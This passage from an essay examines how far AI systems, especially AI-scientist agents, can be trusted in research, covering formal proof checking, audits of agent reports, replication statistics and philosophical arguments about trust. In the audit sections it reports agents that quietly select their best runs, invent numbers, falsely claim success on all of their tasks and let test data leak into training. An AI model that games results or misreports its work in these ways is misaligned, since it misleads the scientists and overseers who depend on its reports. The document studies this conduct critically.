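The calculation is only as reliable as its probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for new ideas. Duede has argued that accuracy on held-out data is enough to justify pursuing a network's suggestions. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues reply that a network can do well on such data by relying on shortcuts, so scientists should also ask whether a suggestion fits what they already know. This check is sensible, but it counts against the surprising suggestions that would teach them the most.

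### Do people find only what they look for?

One objection is that people can recognize in a network only what they already have words for. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues cite Florian Boge's observation that the few concepts scientists have extracted came from simple cases they already knew how to describe. The earlier study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to find many human chess concepts in the network, but those probes could detect only the human concepts they were built to find.

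Schut and colleagues designed their search to avoid this problem. They didn't specify which concepts to look for, and they taught the concepts with puzzles so that nobody had to name them. Even so, when they tried to explain one concept, they related it to familiar ones such as controlling space. They point out that any description in ordinary language will make a concept sound like existing ones, and that a new concept may need a new word.

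In the other cases, people chose the quantities. Mathematicians picked the geometric measurements of the knots, biologists already knew how to measure DNA fragments, and physicists had long used charge and mass to describe dust. Only the relationships between these quantities were new. This is a limitation, but it doesn't make the discoveries trivial. Kepler's third law also relates two quantities that astronomers had already measured.

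The dusty-plasma study also suggests how researchers could get beyond familiar descriptions. The forces its network learned deviate systematically from even the best fit of the standard formula. Yu and colleagues expected this, because the formula leaves out the patches of positive charge below the spheres. Physicists could add those patches to the formula and see whether the deviations disappear. If some remain, physicists would have a specific discrepancy to explain, as astronomers did when a planet strayed from its predicted orbit.

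## How reliable have AI scientists been?

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as proposing hypotheses, testing them and writing up results. In the knot study, the network only predicted signatures, and mathematicians had to work out what the predictions meant. An AI scientist instead states its conclusions in sentences, formulas or proofs, so people can read and dispute them without examining the inside of a network. But those conclusions can still be false, and the paper reporting them may misdescribe the research.

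### From reading papers to writing them

Most current AI scientists are agents, meaning language models that use software tools in a loop. The model generates reasoning and a request for an action, such as a literature search or a simulation. The software performs the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step. In a full run, the agent reads earlier papers, picks a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for an experiment, makes tables and figures, and drafts a paper. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, note that one system produced papers for about $15 each and another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They conclude that such systems often produce plausible results faster than they can show the results are correct.

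*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* uses the term more strictly. It defines an assistant as a system that helps with research under close human direction, an agentic system as one that carries out computational research in several steps, and a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses and runs physical experiments within a fixed domain. An AI scientist must also form hypotheses and revise them when results come in, so a language model that writes a paper doesn't automatically qualify. The first system to qualify was Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. A later robot, Eve, searched for drugs.

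### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows the strictest checks, because a written proof contains everything needed to verify its theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reports that OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair a proof.

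Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only the mistakes somebody had noticed within a day. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Specialists can't read proofs nearly that fast.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, explains that Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. For example, someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and all four are natural numbers. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include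 zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything.

Later in October, OpenAI released a proof, with Lean code, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". It says that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the time OpenAI's algorithm takes. Apart from a factor that grows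 much more slowly, it is

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn whatever c is.

Other researchers soon simplified the proof. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted versions within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary one of 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas were mostly their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to explore proof approaches and formalize sketches. Anthropic had also published a refutation, found by an internal Claude model and checked in Lean. The site that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

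The simpler proofs matter because people can be sure a theorem is true without understanding why. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a difficult proof, then having nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. A Lean check can leave mathematicians in the same position.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model made progress on fewer than one in ten. Each proof can be checked on its own, so these failures don't weaken the successes. But readers can't judge a successful experiment without knowing about the failed attempts.

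### Claims about materials and data

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mixes and heats powders and identifies the products from how they scatter X-rays. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. In the predicted compounds, each element had its own positions in the crystal. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, different elements probably shared the same positions, forming materials that chemists already knew.

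Ceder defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better. Both sides agree that the robots made real powders but disagree about what the powders were, so the weak point was interpreting the measurements.

Interpretation was also the weak point of Kosmos, a system that analyses datasets and searches the literature. For *Kosmos* (2025), expert scientists judged whether a sample of statements from the system's reports was right. They upheld 79.4% of the statements overall, about 86% of those about data analysis, but only 58% of those that interpreted the results. The test may have been a little generous, because when an expert was unsure about an unclear statement, the researchers clarified it or supplied more information and asked again, help that an ordinary reader wouldn't get.

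In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked reports against the code behind them. They started with 188 projects by AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published AI models, and set aside 92 because of missing data, code or other files. In 28 of the remaining 96, the report didn't match the code. For example, one report credited an improvement to a certain way of adding features to the data, but the code did something else. Reruns reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in eight of these the code didn't match the report, which checking only the numbers would have missed.

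Only 26% of the claims held up in reruns. Many reruns failed for practical reasons, such as a missing file, so the other claims weren't necessarily false. But nobody can rely on a result just because it might have held up with the files in place.

### How agents reason

Audits like these examine what an agent reports. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents reach their results, using tasks from eight domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating a molten material or training a model to predict the energies of compounds. Others require the agent to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions are in a solution, a molecule's structure from its spectra, or a network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

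The study ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times, using two simple kinds of software loop. The best combinations of model and loop had near-perfect scores on guided simulations, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and spectrum tasks.

The researchers studied the agents' reasoning through traces, the written records of what an agent thought and did during a run. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label steps in each trace as one of six operations: stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence, making a judgement, updating a belief or committing to an answer. They then drew arrows between steps that depended on each other. An agent that drops a hypothesis after a failed test produces a loop, while one that just uses one tool after another produces a straight chain. On a sample of 25 traces, Claude's labels agreed with those of human experts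 95.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time.

Suppose an agent adds chloride to an unknown solution and a white solid forms. Either silver or lead could cause this. If the agent answers "silver" straight away, it has left its hypothesis untested. It could have added ammonia, which dissolves silver chloride but not lead chloride. If it adds ammonia, sees that the solid doesn't dissolve and still answers "silver", it has ignored evidence. The table shows how common such patterns were.

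| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers evidence and doesn't use it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis and doesn't test it | 53% |
| It revises a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It runs several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. Giving an agent the first steps of an earlier successful run improved its results on tasks with a known procedure, but it got better at identifying ions or molecules only when it received nearly the whole run. The choice of software loop accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, which the researchers measured with separate questions. But both loops were basic, so this is weak evidence about more elaborate systems such as Kosmos.

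Some of these percentages are less worrying than they look. Agents failed to use evidence most often, in 82% of traces, on tasks with a known procedure, which were also the tasks they did best on. A simulation produces many routine outputs that give an agent no reason to change its conclusions. The 60% on tasks that required hypotheses is more worrying, because agents needed the evidence there. The traces also include only what the models wrote, and a model may use a result without mentioning it.

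The models are also old by now. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Newer models have worked out many unfamiliar systems by choosing their own experiments, so they can probably use evidence better than these figures suggest. But Ríos-García and colleagues found that the strongest of their three models reasoned in much the same pattern as the weakest.

### Does poor reasoning matter if the answer is right?

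Ríos-García and colleagues argue that a correct answer is not justified if the agent ignored contrary evidence, because the agent's reliability on new problems is unknown. In the silver example, suppose that at one mine, nine in ten of the samples that form a white solid contain silver and the rest contain lead. An agent that always answers "silver" will be right 90% of the time there, but only half the time at a second mine where lead is as common as silver. An agent that tests each sample with ammonia will be right at both mines. Both agents would answer correctly on a single silver sample, and their scores would be fairly similar even in a long test at the first mine.

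The difference disappears when someone can fully check the answer. The model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis may have searched erratically and ignored its own failed attempts, but its proof is just as valid. A chemist who already plans to test every sample loses only some time if the agent guesses.

Poor reasoning does the most damage when the agent's own experiments are the evidence for its claim. Suppose an agent trains the same network 20 times, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The best run will be about 0.9 points above the average. If the agent reports only that run, it will claim a 0.9-point improvement that is due to chance. A reader can't discover this from the paper, and a rerun with the same random starting values would reproduce the score exactly.

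### Invented, selected and leaked results

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their records show that they were aware of it. Little of the improvement remained after the selection beyond what the rules allowed was removed.

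Other agents have reported results that didn't exist. An independent evaluation of the system that wrote papers for $15 found invented numbers, as well as conclusions that the experiments didn't support. MLR-Bench, a 2025 test of agents on machine-learning research, found invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its developers inspected. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although checks confirmed none of those claims.

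Leaks are a different problem. A leak occurs when test answers reach a model during training or tuning, so a high score no longer shows that the model can handle new cases. Shen and colleagues found leaks in seven of the 96 AutoSOTA projects.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), the largest recent test of open-ended research, had nine agents each write follow-up papers on 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. A language model judged the 135 papers, first for integrity and then for scientific merit. 21 passed the integrity check, and none met all three of the benchmark's conditions.

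Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers to examine these failures. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run from the one the paper named. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. They also had a second model judge 30 of the papers, and it passed twice as many as the first. The exact pass rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, but the traced numbers show that many of the errors are real.

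Human research is not a very high standard for comparison. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* mentions an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models. The attempt could not fully reproduce any of the studies whose code ran. These checks differ too much from the audits of agents to show whether agents or people are more reliable. But an agent that can write a paper every few hours can add errors to the literature much faster than a person can.

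### Testing and checking as the bottleneck

Scientists already seem to have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI tools to scientists, but the answers fit what Kong and colleagues found about AI scientists.

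AI can do some of the checking, but not yet well enough to replace people. Shen and colleagues' auditing system reached the same verdict as their manual audit on 71% of the AutoSOTA projects, compared with 35% for a general coding agent. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, audits of automated peer review found that it overrates papers written by language models and penalizes statements that point out risks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program, which uses no language model, was more dependable but covered less. It certified about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and human annotators could trace 92% of those to the right source. The annotators could also trace most of the numbers it did not certify, so people still have to check the uncertified ones by hand.

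## What should an AI scientist's result show before people rely on it?

An AI scientist can reason badly and still be right, so people have to decide whether to judge how it found a result or the evidence it offers. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery (how somebody arrives at an idea) from the context of justification (how others establish whether it is true). August Kekulé said the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, which nobody counts as evidence for or against the structure.

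In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. The theorem about knots has a proof that doesn't depend on the network, so mathematicians don't need to know how the network predicted signatures. Duede's other example is a 2018 study in which Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. It scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers then found three known physical quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Seismologists can build a theory on those quantities and test it against earthquakes without knowing how the network works.

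A network's opacity matters when its output is itself the claim. If AlphaFold predicts a protein shape that nobody has measured, no separate argument supports the prediction. Biologists need either a measurement or a reason to trust AlphaFold on proteins of that kind.

### When the written reasons may not be the real ones

An AI scientist writes out an argument for its result, but Mo (2026) warns in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that the argument may not describe what the agent did. Colleagues can question a human scientist, who risks their reputation and perhaps their job by giving false answers. An agent faces no such risk, and its answers may not reflect how it reached the result.

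A misleading account, like poor reasoning, does little harm when the result is a proof. It does much more when the result comes from an experiment, because the reader depends on the report to know how many runs there were and which data the agent left out. Mo cites a 2025 evaluation of two open-source AI scientists by Luo and colleagues, who found that the systems could choose favourable benchmarks, let test data into training, misuse measures of success and select results after the fact. Someone reading only the finished papers could easily miss these problems, so the evaluators needed the code and the logs to find them.

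So readers need a complete record of what the agent did, even if they don't know its real motives. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that every factual statement in a machine-written paper should be traceable to a publication, a dataset, a recorded experiment, an analysis that others can run or a formal deduction. Mo adds that software should keep the record automatically during the work. If the agent describes its work afterwards instead, it can omit the same things it left out of the paper.

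A complete record doesn't help if nobody has time to read it. Mo notes that the length of task agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued for five years while people's capacity for checking stayed the same, the gap would grow by a factor of between 250 and 30,000. This extrapolation is very rough, since a task that takes twice as long doesn't necessarily produce twice as much to check, and tools for checking improve too. But even a much smaller gap would leave scientists relying on many results they haven't examined themselves.

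### Inspecting the reasoning or testing the system

One reason to rely on a result is that somebody has followed the reasoning behind it. DENDRAL, a program from 1965, worked out molecules' structures from their mass spectra by generating candidates and eliminating those that didn't fit. Ríos-García and colleagues contrast it with current agents because a chemist could inspect every step DENDRAL took.

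Another reason to rely on a result is that the system that produced it has a good record. *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives the example that a good cup of espresso is reason to expect another if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck. The paper uses this idea to defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a computer's result if a reliable process produced it. The paper was about simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning. Durán looks for three kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable: its technical performance, including on unfamiliar data; its connection to established scientific knowledge; and its survival of debate, testing and replication by other people.

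Durán's main example shows why performance isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell apart two groups: people who had convictions or were wanted for crimes, and people without convictions. It scored 0.954, where guessing scores 0.5. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network wasn't connected to any research on either. Durán concludes that its output gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal.

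A system may also perform well in only one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes more generally that models are often less reliable in use than their accuracy on a curated test set suggests. A single success is even weaker evidence of reliability. When Ríos-García and colleagues had agents repeat the tasks of identifying ions and molecules, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

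Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a trained network fits none of the usual grounds for reliance. Galileo could rely on a telescope without a theory of refraction because the same physical process made it work every time. Scientists rely on a simulation because they know which equations it solves. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because somebody has checked the proof. With a network, no physical process connects the output to the world, nobody knows the rules it follows, and nobody can evaluate its reasons, if it has any. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but he thinks the justification will be of a new kind. Experiments on the networks themselves may supply part of it.

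The contrast with instruments seems to me mostly one of degree, but the degree is large.

A network's limits are harder to state than a thermometer's, which are just a range of temperatures, because a network with thousands of inputs can fail on unusual combinations of them that nobody thought to test. The comparison with experts works better for AI scientists than for the networks Duede had in mind, because an AI scientist gives reasons that people can evaluate, whether or not those reasons produced the result. People should look for different things depending on the kind of claim.

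### Proofs

A proof needs a machine check of the reasoning and a human check of the formal statement. A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem was false because it allowed zero, but a mistranslated statement can also be true and worthless. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, attains its maximum. In other words, there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If a translator swaps the order of "there is an x" and "for every y", the statement says that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). That is true of any function, since x can be y. Lean would accept the proof, and later papers could cite a trivial statement as a deep result.

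Automatic translation is also least faithful when the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the system had corrected a student's small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, because Lean would not otherwise accept the step.

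In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the right factors, so it passed Lean's check even though the written proof was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in more serious work too. OpenAI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, because it uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong, only that the code doesn't show it is right. To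 use the theorem, it is therefore enough to read the formal statement and its definitions, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step.

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) describes an attempt to extend machine checking to empirical questions, such as how long a cup of coffee takes to cool. An agent proposed assumptions, Lean checked that the answer followed from them, and a person reviewed the assumptions and the conclusion. The reviewer never had to read more than 97 lines, while the full proofs ran to as many as 428. Two agents answered all four questions correctly. But Lean can't establish that coffee loses heat in the way the agent assumed, so someone still has to test that by measuring the coffee's temperature.

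### Predictions

The best test of a predictive model uses data that did not exist when its developers trained it. Unlike next year's measurements, held-out data from the same collection may share the training data's errors or leak into training. The test data has to be newer than the training data for every part of the system, including any language model the system uses to read the literature.

*VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind for perovskite solar cells, a fast-improving alternative to silicon cells. Its agents used a database built from papers published up to April 2025 to anticipate devices that other researchers reported a year later. New devices often resemble recent ones, so the fairest comparison would be with a forecast that continues existing trends.

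A prediction should also come with a stated range of validity. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses a network that supplied part of a climate model. The network failed when sea-surface temperatures rose by more than 4 kelvin, beyond anything in its training data. Scientists could still use it for smaller changes if they knew about the limit. Computational reliabilism has no method for finding such limits, as Buijsman and Durán admit, so developers have to look for them case by case.

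The limit can also apply to particular kinds of prediction. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures of GPCRs, a family of cell-surface receptors, in which AlphaFold 3 got the overall shape right but often misplaced the attached molecule. Yao and colleagues' system measures the accuracy of each category of data and withholds claims that depend on the least reliable categories, such as data on how long a solar cell lasts.

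When a prediction comes from solving equations, researchers can test the program on a problem whose answer they already know. Fung (2026), in *A Reproducible Demonstration of AI-Assisted Scientific Workflow on Canonical Benchmarks*, did this with code written largely by AI. He chose the answer first,

u = sin(πx) sin(πy)

and worked out that the equation −∇²u = f has this solution when f = 2π² sin(πx) sin(πy). The program then received f and had to recover u. Halving the spacing of its grid should cut the error to about a quarter, and it did. This shows that the program solves its equation correctly, but the equation may still be the wrong one for the system under study.

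### Causal claims and replication

A causal claim needs a test that changes the supposed cause and checks whether the effect follows. An agent searching hospital records might find that patients who take a certain drug live longer, but the reason could be that doctors mostly give it to healthier patients. A trial that assigns the drug at random rules out that explanation. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, advises the people supervising them to separate association from mechanism, inspect which data an agent excluded and ask what evidence would change its claim.

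Even a good experiment can give a positive result by chance, and this becomes a bigger problem when agents can test thousands of ideas. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true. Each experiment has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, meaning that it detects a true effect 80% of the time. On average, 40 of the 50 true hypotheses and 47.5 of the 950 false ones test positive, so only about 46% of the positive results are true.

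If another team independently repeats each positive experiment, 32 of the 40 true effects pass again, but only about 2.4 of the false ones do. The share of positive results that are true rises to 93%. As the table shows, this improvement depends on the errors being independent.

| What happens after the first positive result | True effects left | False ones left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
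| Someone reruns the same code on the same data | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| A new experiment repeats the flaw behind half the false positives | 32 | 24.9 | 56% |
| A new experiment shares no flaws with the first | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |

*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) argues that a scientific claim needs evidence suited to its domain, and that a model's confidence or internal agreement is not enough. Rerunning the code can catch an invented number, but it uses the same data, so any accidental pattern will appear again. A new experiment by a copy of the same agent may not be much better if both copies make the same mistake in the analysis. A replication with new samples is only partly independent if it shares an instrument or a model with the first experiment.

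The calculation has a compact form. Each independent positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the power divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after k positive results = prior odds × (0.80 / 0.05)ᵏ

The prior odds here are 50 to 950, or about 0.053, and each positive result multiplies them by 16. If ideas became easier to generate and the share of true hypotheses fell from 5% to 1% as a result, only 14% of first positives would be true. One successful replication would raise this to 72%, compared with 93% when the share is 5%.

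Trying several analyses and reporting only the best one produces more false positives. With five independent attempts at each hypothesis, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 23%, which gives about 215 false positives. Even if the agent also found all 50 true effects, fewer than one in five of its positive results would be true. Readers can allow for this only if the agent committed to one analysis beforehand or recorded all five.

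### Raising the standard with the stakes

Whether 93% is good enough depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Suppose acting on a true claim brings a benefit B and acting on a false one does harm H. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability p that the claim is true satisfies

p > H / (B + H)

If the harm and benefit are equal, a probability above 50% is enough. If a useless treatment would do 20 times as much harm as a working one does good, doctors need more than 95%, so one replication in the example isn't enough. A second would raise the probability to 99.5%. Philosophers call the problem of setting such thresholds inductive risk. The thresholds for pursuing an idea are much lower, since a follow-up study usually does far less harm than a mistaken treatment.

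*How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) also recommends that scientists consider the consequences of failure when they use AI in everyday research. For high-consequence uses, it suggests formal evaluation, such as comparing an AI system's output with a carefully checked set of examples. Mo proposes checking every result automatically, having people inspect a random sample, and fully reviewing high-stakes claims.

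Inspecting a random sample of an agent's results takes little effort and gives people some information about how reliable the agent is. If 5% of the results are wrong, inspecting 60 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But it doesn't show which of the uninspected results are wrong, so sampling is a reasonable way to monitor routine measurements and a poor way to decide whether to approve a drug.

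### Who pays for the checking

Writing a plausible paper used to take months of skilled work, which discouraged people from submitting worthless ones. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has removed much of this deterrent without making papers correspondingly easier to check. Peer review is also under strain, since AI wrote 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference, according to a *Nature* report that Ma cites.

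Ma also points out that an author organizes an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it from the prose. Ma proposes publishing a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a map that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Suppose 30 groups each need ten hours to check a paper. If the author spends 20 hours on a map that halves their work, the total falls from 300 hours to 170, though the author does more of the work.

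The incentive is sound, but an AI system can generate a plausible map as easily as a plausible paper. A link from a claim to a dataset shows readers where to look, but someone still has to check whether the data support the claim. Blueprints would probably help most with careful authors, whose work needs checking least. For other authors, a journal could refuse to review an agent's paper until the people submitting it had rerun the analysis and named someone responsible for each part. That would also make it harder to submit hundreds of papers at once.

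### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a different kind of system with colleagues in 2025. Despite its name, their "Scientist AI" would not be an AI scientist that runs projects by itself. It would have no goals of its own and would only explain observations and answer questions. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use all of them to give the probability of an answer:

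P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory, data) × P(theory | data)

The sum is over the competing theories. For example, the object on a circular orbit could be obeying either an inverse-square law or a spring-like one, and a Scientist AI that had seen only this orbit should keep both laws as possibilities. If asked for the object's radius 0.4 time units after a release from rest at radius 2, it should give some probability to 1.98 and some to 1.84. An AI scientist that had settled on one law would give only one of these answers, with no warning that the other was possible.

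Bengio's main motive is safety. A system that doesn't pursue goals should be less likely to deceive people, and it could estimate the risk of actions that other AI systems propose. Its probabilities would also be useful in science, because people need them when the standard of evidence depends on the stakes.

They would still have to test whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims the system rates at 90% turn out to be true. Calibration isn't enough, though. A system that gave a probability of 5% to each of the 1,000 hypotheses in the earlier example would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Calibration is also measured on past claims, so, like accuracy, it could fail in a new field. And if the system doesn't generate the true theory, the sum leaves it out.

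### Should AI meet a higher bar than people?

Inkeri Koskinen argued in 2023 that science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their tools, and that nobody can take full responsibility for an AI system too opaque to understand. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that this standard is too strict, since parents are responsible for what a three-year-old does without understanding the child's brain. Scientists also lack full access to their own thinking, and sometimes give reasons they constructed afterwards. Others can still trust their claims because of external checks such as replication and reporting rules, and Peters thinks developers and auditors can provide similar checks for AI. He also worries that Koskinen's argument would excuse developers from responsibility for systems they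 chose to build.

Peters is right that opacity alone doesn't justify a higher standard. If a claim needs a 95% chance of being true before doctors act on it, that threshold applies whoever made the claim. But it may take more evidence to reach 95% when the claim comes from an AI scientist. Human scientists share training and fashions but don't all make the same mistakes, whereas a thousand laboratories using one model could all repeat the same error. An agent can also test many more unlikely ideas than a person can, which lowers the chance that any one positive result is true.

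These reasons concern error rates and shared errors, so they can apply to people as well. A large project published in 2015 tried to replicate psychology studies and got statistically significant results for only 36% of them. A finding from a field with that record needs an independent replication even if no AI system was involved.
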